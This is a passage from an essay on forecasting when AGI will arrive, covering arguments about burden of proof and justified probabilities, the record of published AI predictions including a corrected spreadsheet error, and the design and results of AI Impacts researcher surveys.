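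That forecast has held up only in part. Yudkowsky expected people to fear looking foolish for saying AGI was near until very close to the end, but by 2025 the head of Anthropic was predicting it within a year or two. He also treated an AI that seemed smart in conversation as more or less an AGI already. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, a reader returned to the essay to ask whether it qualified. Yudkowsky was right that the signs would be disputable, since people were still arguing four years later over whether AGI existed.

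The opposite shortcut is to conclude that AGI is probably near because nobody can rule it out. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that AI able to do any remote worker's job might be only a few years away. Yudkowsky replied that AGI by 2027 was plausible "because we are too ignorant to rule it out". *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, an article from Vox's Future Perfect newsletter reposted by Portside, quotes this reply and agrees with it. In a graph, Aschenbrenner had compared successive models to people at different ages and placed an automated AI researcher six factors of ten above GPT-4. The article questions his choice of six rather than five, seven or ten.

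GPT-4 came out in 2023. If six factors of ten take until 2027, ten would take until about 2030 at the same pace. Aschenbrenner's choice of six therefore matters less than it seems to, as long as the pace holds and some point on the graph corresponds to an automated researcher. Nobody knew whether either condition was true. Yudkowsky's remark is a good reason to keep 2027 on the list of possible years, but it doesn't help us decide whether to give that year a probability of 2% or 40%.

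The last shortcut is to infer that an early prediction will fail because previous ones did. Past failures are a good reason to trust a forecaster less. If someone has announced every year since 1960 that AGI is five years away, he would have made the next announcement anyway, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the reader's prior unchanged. It should lower her estimate only if he is less likely to make such announcements when AGI is near. The record also can't contain a success yet, because AGI arrives only once and every prediction that comes due before then must fail.

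Sceptics have made failed predictions too. The Vox writer had covered AI for six years and kept hearing that language models would never manage some simple task, which they then managed months or years later. Experts had once told the writer that deep learning could never be used for programming, which became one of its strongest uses. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks most growth follows an S-curve that levels off, fitted one to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at around 72%, though he called the figure notional. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that internet use in the United States is now around 92% and still rising. If past failures are a reason to dismiss all early dates, they are also a reason to dismiss many late ones.

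### The burden of proof

Some people accept that both sides need support but think that those who predict AGI soon need much more of it. Karnofsky discussed this view in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He admitted that he had at first found such predictions too wild to believe without very good arguments. He thought this reaction usually comes from a simple way of looking at the question that makes the claim improbable. Most startups don't become Google, for example, so a founder who says hers will must explain what is different about it. On this account, a claim has a burden of proof when its prior probability is low, and the size of the burden is the likelihood ratio needed to overcome that prior.

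Karnofsky forecast when AI would be able to automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He gave this more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. For comparison, he cited a report based on little more than how long and how hard people had tried to build AGI. Its best guesses for those years were 8%, 13% and 20%. To move from the report's numbers to his, a reader would need evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by about 1.3 for 2036, almost 7 for 2060 and 8 for 2100. That is a substantial requirement, but good evidence could meet it.

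Starting from the same prior, confidence in a late date also requires evidence. If the chance of AGI by 2100 starts at 20%, someone who is 95% sure it won't arrive by then needs evidence that is almost five times as likely if AGI doesn't arrive by 2100 as if it does.

A much lower prior would change this. Karnofsky considered the objection that, with so many centuries past and future, any given one has perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise that to only 0.8%. But AGI could arrive this century without making it the most important in history, so 1 in 1,000 is a prior for a different claim. Much of the dispute over who bears the burden of proof comes from disagreement about which comparison to start from.

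Fisher and Severini place a "formidable argumentative burden" on what they call strong transformationalists, who think it inevitable that AI will transform society. That seems right, because a modest likelihood ratio can't justify near-certainty. They distinguish this view from the weaker one that transformation is likely, which needs less support. They also describe strong sceptics, who doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology over long periods. A strong sceptic can reject Kurzweil's date of 2029 but can't then predict "not this century", because that is also a long-range prediction.

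### Whether any number is justified

The discussion so far has assumed that the reader has a prior to revise. A stronger sceptical position is that for some questions nobody can justify a number at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues this about estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. It addresses those estimates and their use by governments, not dates for AGI.

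Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways in which a forecaster might persuade a sceptic. One is induction from past cases, as when an insurer uses the accident records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to human extinction caused by AI. Another is deduction from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency, but there is no such theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

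In a months-long tournament in 2022, forecasters tried to persuade one another about the risk of extinction by 2100. Among AI experts, the middle half of estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, the median was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, as one would expect if the evidence was weak and people kept their priors.

They think a good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because it hardly shows whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

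The point about theory applies almost unchanged to dates. One of their examples of a weak deductive method is estimating the computing power AGI needs from that of the brain, as Kurzweil did. The lack of similar cases is a less severe problem for dates, since researchers have pursued many ambitious goals and some have succeeded, although people can still disagree about which goals resemble AGI.

The problem with rare events mostly disappears unless the forecast covers a very short period, because "AGI within 20 years" is not a one-in-a-million event on most people's estimates. If twenty independent events each have a true probability of 20%, a forecaster who says 20% for each has a better than 95% chance of outscoring one who says 60%. But skill on those twenty questions may not carry over to AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, would not believe a successful election forecaster who said,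 without evidence, that aliens were about to land.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasting AI milestones, and say that past skill at it would be some evidence of future skill. But they worry about how the milestones are defined. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number. But the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which they thought too weak a test to matter much for policy.

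How far the political part of their argument applies depends on how a forecast is used. They hold that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, so those who want restrictions must defend their probabilities. This principle is about the use of state power and doesn't make the predicted event any less likely. It would apply to a government that banned a technology because of an AGI date, but hardly at all to a university deciding what to teach.

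Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development was likely to increase existential risk. One reader of the essay objected that uncertainty weakens this claim too, asking how they could be confident of it if nobody can estimate the risk.

### Replies, and a range in place of a number

The usual reply to people who refuse to give a probability is that their decisions imply one. Suppose preparing for AGI costs a company $1 million and saves it $10 million only if AGI arrives within ten years. If the company wants the best average result, it should prepare when the chance of that is above 10%. Its decision therefore shows whether it is acting as if the chance is above or below 10%.

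This argument is a good reply to someone who thinks silence is neutral, but it proves less than people often claim. The company's choice shows only whether its implied probability is above or below 10%. The argument also assumes that people should decide by weighing outcomes by their probabilities, which some philosophers reject. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends choosing whichever option best survives criticism. That may work well when criticism eliminates all but one option. But when the options differ mainly in how they would turn out under early and late AGI, critics will eventually have to discuss how likely early and late AGI are.

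Other defenders of numbers stress communication. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues that "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and that people might act differently on the two. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Metaculus product manager Molly Hickman argues, among other things, that probabilities let people track who has been right. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that a unique event can in principle be given a probability, but they consider these particular numbers unreliable.

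Alexander also says that a person with no knowledge should answer 50%, though he adds that people always know something. The 50% rule doesn't work for dates, because someone who knew nothing would have to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, which would leave no chance of its arriving in the 2040s.

He is more convincing when he says that a probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. A coin known to be fair and a coin biased in an unknown direction both get 50% for heads. He thinks anyone who cares about the difference can ask the forecaster. Forecasters can also volunteer this information by giving a range of probabilities. An 80% interval covers years within one distribution, whereas a range of probabilities shows that the forecaster is unsure which distribution to use.

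The report that Karnofsky cited gives a probability of 1% to 18% for AGI by 2036, and 5% to 35% by 2100. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favor of AGI by 2100 moves the second range to between 6% and 39%, and a ratio of 5 moves it to between 21% and 73%. Even fairly strong evidence can therefore leave the range wide if the forecaster was very unsure at the start.

Lohn proposes a different way to separate ignorance from chance in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He imagines a die with only three of its six sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so what he calls the Belief in a star is one in six. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is four in six. Someone asked for a single probability might say one in three, based on the visible sides.

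Lohn applied the distinction between Belief and Plausibility to catastrophe, but it also works for dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks the evidence supports AGI by 2040 to degree 0.1, supports a later date or none to degree 0.2, and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance. Then AGI by 2040 has a Belief of 0.1 and a Plausibility of 0.8, while the later outcome has a Belief of 0.2 and a Plausibility of 0.9. Both outcomes are highly plausible, but neither has much support. Yudkowsky's comment on 2027 was a claim about Plausibility, and a listener who took it as a claim of high probability would have misunderstood him.

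Lohn acknowledges that these numbers are still judgements, and combining them is awkward. In his example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will happen. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. An analyst who asked the experts only how certain they were of a catastrophe would not know which result to use.

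A range also won't always settle a decision. If the company needs a probability above 10% to justify preparing, a range of 15% to 40% justifies preparing and a range of 1% to 5% justifies waiting. A range of 1% to 18% falls on both sides of the threshold, so the company must either find better evidence or decide whether it would rather risk preparing too early or too late.

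## The record of published predictions

The common claim that experts have always said AGI is twenty years away, and have always been wrong, is based mostly on one collection of 95 predictions and a few quotations from the 1950s and 1960s. Neither supports the claim as well as people tend to assume.

### When experts make good predictions

Research on expert judgement gave reasons to doubt these dates before anybody counted them. It suggests that accuracy depends mainly on the task and less on the person. Experts tend to do well when they face similar problems many times, find out quickly whether they were right, and can break a problem into parts. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain learns the outcome the next day and may make thousands of such forecasts in a career, whereas a researcher who says AGI is 25 years away may have retired by that date.

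In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared AGI forecasting with a list of ten conditions that affect how well experts perform. Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sotala at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked. Armstrong and Sotala found that only one condition clearly favoured the forecasters, which was that people expect some predictions about AI to be wrong. They worried most about the lack of feedback.

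Forecasters can partly make up for this by splitting the question into smaller ones, fitting a model to data, or making shorter-range predictions that test their judgement. Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprising number had done none of these, and that some openly relied on their feelings. Others predicted AGI for the year when computers would match some property of the brain, often without arguing that computing power was all that researchers lacked.

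Experts have had no chance to learn from their mistakes about when AGI will arrive, which is a good reason to expect large errors in their predictions, however much they know about AI. But we can't infer from this whether their dates will be too early or too late, or whether they predict better than other people, who have had no practice either.

### Ninety-five predictions

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for something like AGI. The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, explained how he had reduced each to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. If someone gave a year a 50% chance, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median answer. If someone predicted AI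 a little below or above human level, he left the date as it was. (The collection includes his own guess from 2007, which was 2207. He counted it as a non-expert's and no longer stood by it.)

Some of these choices affected the results. Armstrong noticed that "within thirty years" could be a range, which his rule would turn into 15 years, or an end date, which would stay at 30. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* (the Singularity Institute later became MIRI) is an edited version of the collection that doesn't use midpoints. Instead, it gives the earliest year by which each statement implied that AGI was more likely than not, and the latest year by which it implied that AGI was less likely than not. AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results and predictions that were not really about AGI, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. The median date was 2030 under Armstrong's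 rules, 2037 on the first new measure and 2033 on the second.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reported a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 26 years even after excluding dates beyond 2100.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about how people choose dates. One is that forecasters always place AGI 15 to 25 years away, because they can then claim to be working on something important without being proved wrong during their careers. In the collection, 34 of the 95 predictions placed AGI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence, and that caution seems right, because Armstrong's midpoint rule may have produced some of the clustering. The rule would turn "within forty years" into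 20 years if he read the phrase as a range. Some forecasters may also have said twenty because it is a round number.

The other theory is the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* formulated in 2007. It holds that people expect AGI at about the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Schank's early forecast of "within my lifetime" fits this well. To test the law, Armstrong and Sotala took 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

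Comparing predictions by age tests the law more directly. If it were true, a 30-year-old would tend to put AGI about fifty years away and a 65-year-old about twenty. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is almost exactly zero. Some individuals may still choose dates they hope to live to see, but the group as a whole showed no such pattern.

### The spreadsheet error

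The best-known finding of the 2012 study was that experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. Among supposed experts, 34% placed AGI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of supposed non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that both groups were guessing in much the same way. The sequel repeated the claim, with standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that the finding from their 2012 comparison of experts and non-experts was based on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. It did have a column showing how each person had reached their prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had the "expert authority" label and 33 did not, which matched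 the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. Sotala suggested that they must have misread this column.

The "expert" label seems to have covered experts who offered only their intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts said. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Brooks, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, the mathematician I. J. Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec all appeared in both groups, because the collection included several predictions by each of them. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Grace thought that only about ten of the 95 labels were obviously wrong about expertise, so the two groups were not random. But she didn't think one could learn much about experts from the result.

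In April 2026, the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues still quoted the original finding, ten years after its authors had accepted that it was wrong.

Grace did not have time to identify the experts properly and repeat the analysis. The nearest substitute divides forecasters into four groups: researchers working specifically on AGI, other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. Armstrong reanalysed the predicted waits for these groups, and Grace published his figures with her correction. The first two columns below give his figures, and the median dates come from AI Impacts.

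| Group | AGI 10–25 years away | AGI more than 75 years away | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

These groups differ, but the groups are tiny. The medians for futurists and others rest on six predictions each, and the 54% for AGI researchers appears to be seven predictions out of 13. The dates for AGI researchers and other AI researchers are 18 years apart, but nobody yet knows which group is more accurate.

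The correction therefore removes the evidence that experts are no better than other people at predicting when AGI will arrive, but provides no evidence that they are better. The argument about feedback, the wide spread of dates and the failure of the Maes-Garreau law did not depend on the spreadsheet's labels. The clustering is weaker than it looked before the correction. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others", but AI researchers made only slightly more predictions in that range than beyond 75 years.

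Armstrong and Sotala had also compared 15 predictions that had already failed with the rest of the collection. The gap between when a prediction was made and the date it gave looked much the same in both groups, so Armstrong and Sotala thought newer predictions might suffer from the same biases. Grace's correction didn't address a selection problem in this comparison. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so one made in 1990 had to be for no more than 22 years ahead. The failed predictions were therefore bound to include many short gaps, whatever biases the forecasters had.

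### Whether the field was always too optimistic

Some founders of AI were much too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was about thirty years too early. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that machines would be designing better machines, and transforming science, by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his date had moved sixteen years later in the space of eight years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

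In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many AI predictions to their sources and found that people often exaggerate the most famous ones. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do", but he also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and providing face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. The technical part of Simon's forecast was still badly wrong, because machines in 1980 could do only a small fraction of human work.

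In 1970 the journalist Darrach, whom the spreadsheet labelled an expert authority, wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky may never have made this still more extreme prediction. He denied the quotation when he saw it in print and later called it "made up". The article also got Alan Turing's name wrong, calling him "Ronald Turing". Bert Raphael, a researcher who spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

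Minsky later said he had agreed with John McCarthy's estimate of four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could not find him endorsing that range before 1981, and Minsky's statements from the 1960s were optimistic. Although the *Life* quotation is poor evidence of the date Minsky had in mind, his denial is not good evidence that he was cautious at the time.

Other prominent scientists were less hopeful. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, Minsky bet that an existing IBM computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long they would have to wait, and whether he would live to see it. Because Shannon and Pierce gave no dates, a collection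 of dated predictions would leave out their doubts.

The Dartmouth organisers hoped that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think this plan would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time, since the organisers were as expert as anyone could be and had broken the problem into parts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI, but he correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism about it would fade. This case can't show how often outsiders beat experts, because Armstrong and colleagues were studying famous predictions whose outcomes they already knew.

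A better guide to what the field believed is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported that they had been asked the previous year how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. Sotala, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, gives the counts:

| Answer | Respondents |
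|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

Only 17 of the 63 people who answered Michie's survey, or 27%, said twenty years or less. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015) observed in *Michie and overoptimism* that this was longer than the median in almost all later surveys, which was usually thirty to forty years.

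The 17 respondents who said twenty years or less had been proved wrong by 1992. The 20 who said fifty years were also too early if AGI did not exist in 2022. If it arrives in 2030, the year of Kokotajlo's median, fifty years will have been only eight years too short. Some of these respondents may have meant 35 or 40 years, though, because there was no option between twenty and fifty. The remaining 26 have not yet been proved wrong.

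The poll has serious limits. Michie said little about how it was done, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran it himself. The results don't show how confident the respondents were. Michie himself wrote that an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress was "lacking at present". Still, the poll has 63 answers, while the original collection has only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Armstrong's rule for groups of experts reduced those 63 answers to one date, which counted no more than Darrach's article.

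Experts also did not keep announcing that AGI was twenty years away. Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992 in the collection, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three were based on extrapolations of computing power. In 1984, during the boom in expert systems, senior researchers held a panel to warn that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter".

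AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AGI about equally far in the future, apart from six made before 1980. All six predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of thirty years. If they were independent, this would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, but they probably weren't, because most came from the field's first generation, who knew one another's views. The evidence for early optimism is reasonably good, but it concerns a small group of people and had largely stopped applying to the wider field by 1972.

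### Who publishes a date

People who volunteer a date for AGI are not a random sample of those who have an opinion. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* illustrates this with ten hypothetical authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect AGI in different decades of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others have no reason to. A researcher who collects predictions from the books will find a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten authors is 2050.

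AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people to estimate the size of this effect. For AI researchers, the median date was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in interviews by the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. For AGI researchers, it was 2033 in public statements, 2040 in a survey at a 2009 AGI conference and 2031 in Kruel's interviews. Overall, survey dates were perhaps a decade later. The estimate is rough because the groups are small and only loosely matched. The true gap could be larger, since someone who says in public that AGI will exist by 2060 may expect it much sooner.

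Michie's poll supports the same conclusion. Sotala compared its answers with the published predictions and found the respondents clearly more pessimistic, though he stressed that this was a single data point.

Surveying every expert would remove the bias from who chooses to publish, but not the bias from who becomes an expert. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to enter the field, and even more likely to work on AGI, and that this may make experts' dates decades too early. AGI researchers' earlier dates could come from this bias or from knowing more about how close AGI is, so the gap between groups doesn't measure the bias.

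The people who assembled the collection introduced a further bias. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions in the edited version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and Kruel's interviews. Yudkowsky belonged to the futurist circle and had co-founded the institute that commissioned the search. Kruel published most of his interviews on a website the institute had created. Contractors with different contacts, such as machine learning researchers, might have found quite different dates.

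### How much the predictions can establish

These forecasts disagree so widely that most of them cannot be accurate. If the dates roughly followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 26 years, no more than about 30% of them could fall within ten years of the correct date, whenever AGI arrives. A typical published date is therefore likely to be wrong by more than a decade.

It is much less clear whether the errors will mostly be in one direction. AI Impacts points out that many predictions can be wrong by decades while the collection as a whole is still informative. For example, the median date under Armstrong's rules was 2030, which is also Kokotajlo's median. If AGI arrives that year, roughly half the predictions will have been too early and half too late. The median would have been accurate, but that would count as only one success because the 65 predictions overlap.

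The collection also can't show how much more likely experts are to say "twenty years" when AGI is that close than when it isn't (the likelihood ratio), because nobody knows which predictions, if any, were made when AGI was twenty years away. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1965 was wrong, but someone who said it in 2010 could still be right.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any date for AGI, and that advice is still sound despite the error in their paper. A reader who hears a confident forecast of 2035 has good reason to allow for dates well before and well after it. There is much less support for moving the whole forecast later because Simon's and Minsky's predictions were too early, since that treats a few founders of the field as representative of everyone who came after them.

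## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting panels

A survey asks a whole group the same question, including people who would never have published a forecast. But the headline date depends on who replies, how the question is worded and how the researchers combine the answers, and each of these can move it by years or decades.

### From many answers to one date

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of people when they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They used a lower standard for HLMI than Grace and colleagues do. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081 for the 50% question. Respondents could name any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers could raise the mean by decades while barely changing the median.

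The mix of respondents mattered too. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the 170 people who answered were among the hundred most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. The AGI group's median was 2040 and the medians of the other three groups were 2048 to 2050, so the overall date would probably have been later with fewer AGI researchers. Similarly, *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) found that, among people at three AI conferences in 2018, those at the conference on human-level AI expected machines to automate human work sooner than the others did, and with less uncertainty.

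AI Impacts surveys a broader group in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The researchers tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI research venues. They found 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

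A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for this would make the overall date slightly earlier. These checks make a large bias less likely, but they don't show what the 85% who didn't reply believed.

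Grace and her colleagues asked the timing question in two ways. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled probability distribution over dates would give consistent answers to both versions. But the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. Grace and her colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. Their published 50% date of 2047 therefore falls between the two groups' dates of 2040 and 2057.

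Each respondent supplied only three points. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to them, from a family called the gamma distribution, and then averaged the curves. With n respondents, the combined probability for year t is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n,

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Suppose one person gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 20%. Their average is 55%, so their combined median falls before 2040, although neither of them thinks the chances by 2040 are anywhere near even.

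Averaging the years directly would not work because some respondents answered "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years. In the raw answers, the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tests how much these technical choices matter. The type of curve has little effect on the combined forecast. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One person who gave a 90% chance within 150 years ended up with a fitted chance of 99.98%. But flexible curves that matched every answer exactly produced almost the same combined forecast. Taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean has a larger effect. It narrows the distribution, because extreme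 views have less influence on a median. Adamczewski chose the median for his own summary, but had very little confidence that it was an improvement.

### The AI Impacts dates since 2016

According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey contacted researchers from two conferences, and 352 of them (21%) responded. The fourth survey's results came out in September 2026, 21 months after AI Impacts collected the answers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 authors, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

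| Survey conducted | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) changed little between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The 2023 survey was the first after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It was also the first to recruit from six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change.

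Other answers changed much less. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 specific tasks in both 2022 and 2023. The expected dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. If researchers had brought their HLMI dates forward because they saw less work remaining, one might expect the task dates to have moved more. But respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates had less room to move.

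The 2023 answers are also slightly inconsistent. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. That is three years after the date for HLMI, when machines should be better than people at every task, including mathematics. The gap could be noise, since different respondents answered the two questions, but it doesn't suggest that people derived their HLMI dates from a list of what machines still had to learn.

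The respondents also disagreed widely. Among those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. Grace and colleagues estimated the average opinion more precisely in 2023 than in 2022 because they had more respondents, not because opinions had converged.

The researchers think that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the latest survey, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. These staff know more about unreleased systems, but many also have a financial interest in AI's success. Including more of them would probably make the survey's forecast date earlier, though not necessarily more accurate.

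A newer poll is much weaker evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in October 2026. About 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a far lower bar than HLMI. Yet 52% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have believed this while also believing that AGI already exists or will within five years. They may expect the breakthrough soon, but a date that depends on one is hard to support, as the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky showed.

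### Why tasks and occupations produced different dates

AI Impacts asked about tasks in the HLMI question and occupations in the FAOL question, but told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" in both. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so a consistent respondent should give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI by any given year. But the combined FAOL date was 69 years later than the HLMI date in the 2023 survey and 56 years later in the latest one. AI Impacts assigned most questions to respondents at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from a difference of opinion between the two groups.

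Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This can't explain much of the gap. Among people asked for probabilities by fixed dates, the median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years but only a 10% chance of FAOL within 50. For expected disruption alone to explain that difference, a respondent would have to think there was at least an 80% chance of a major disruption to science in the next 50 years. If the chance were lower, the probability of FAOL would be above 10% even if any major disruption would prevent it.

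Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption. This is an easy mistake, and Sarma and colleagues made it in their review for RAND, which describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment". If respondents read the question that way, their forecasts included the time companies need to install machines and change how they work. They may also have pictured physical labour when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

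The order of the questions is another likely cause. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most popular category was "Computer and Mathematical", which includes their own work. Thinking about the most difficult jobs can lead people to give a much later date than they would if they were thinking about work in general. In the 2018 conference survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years.

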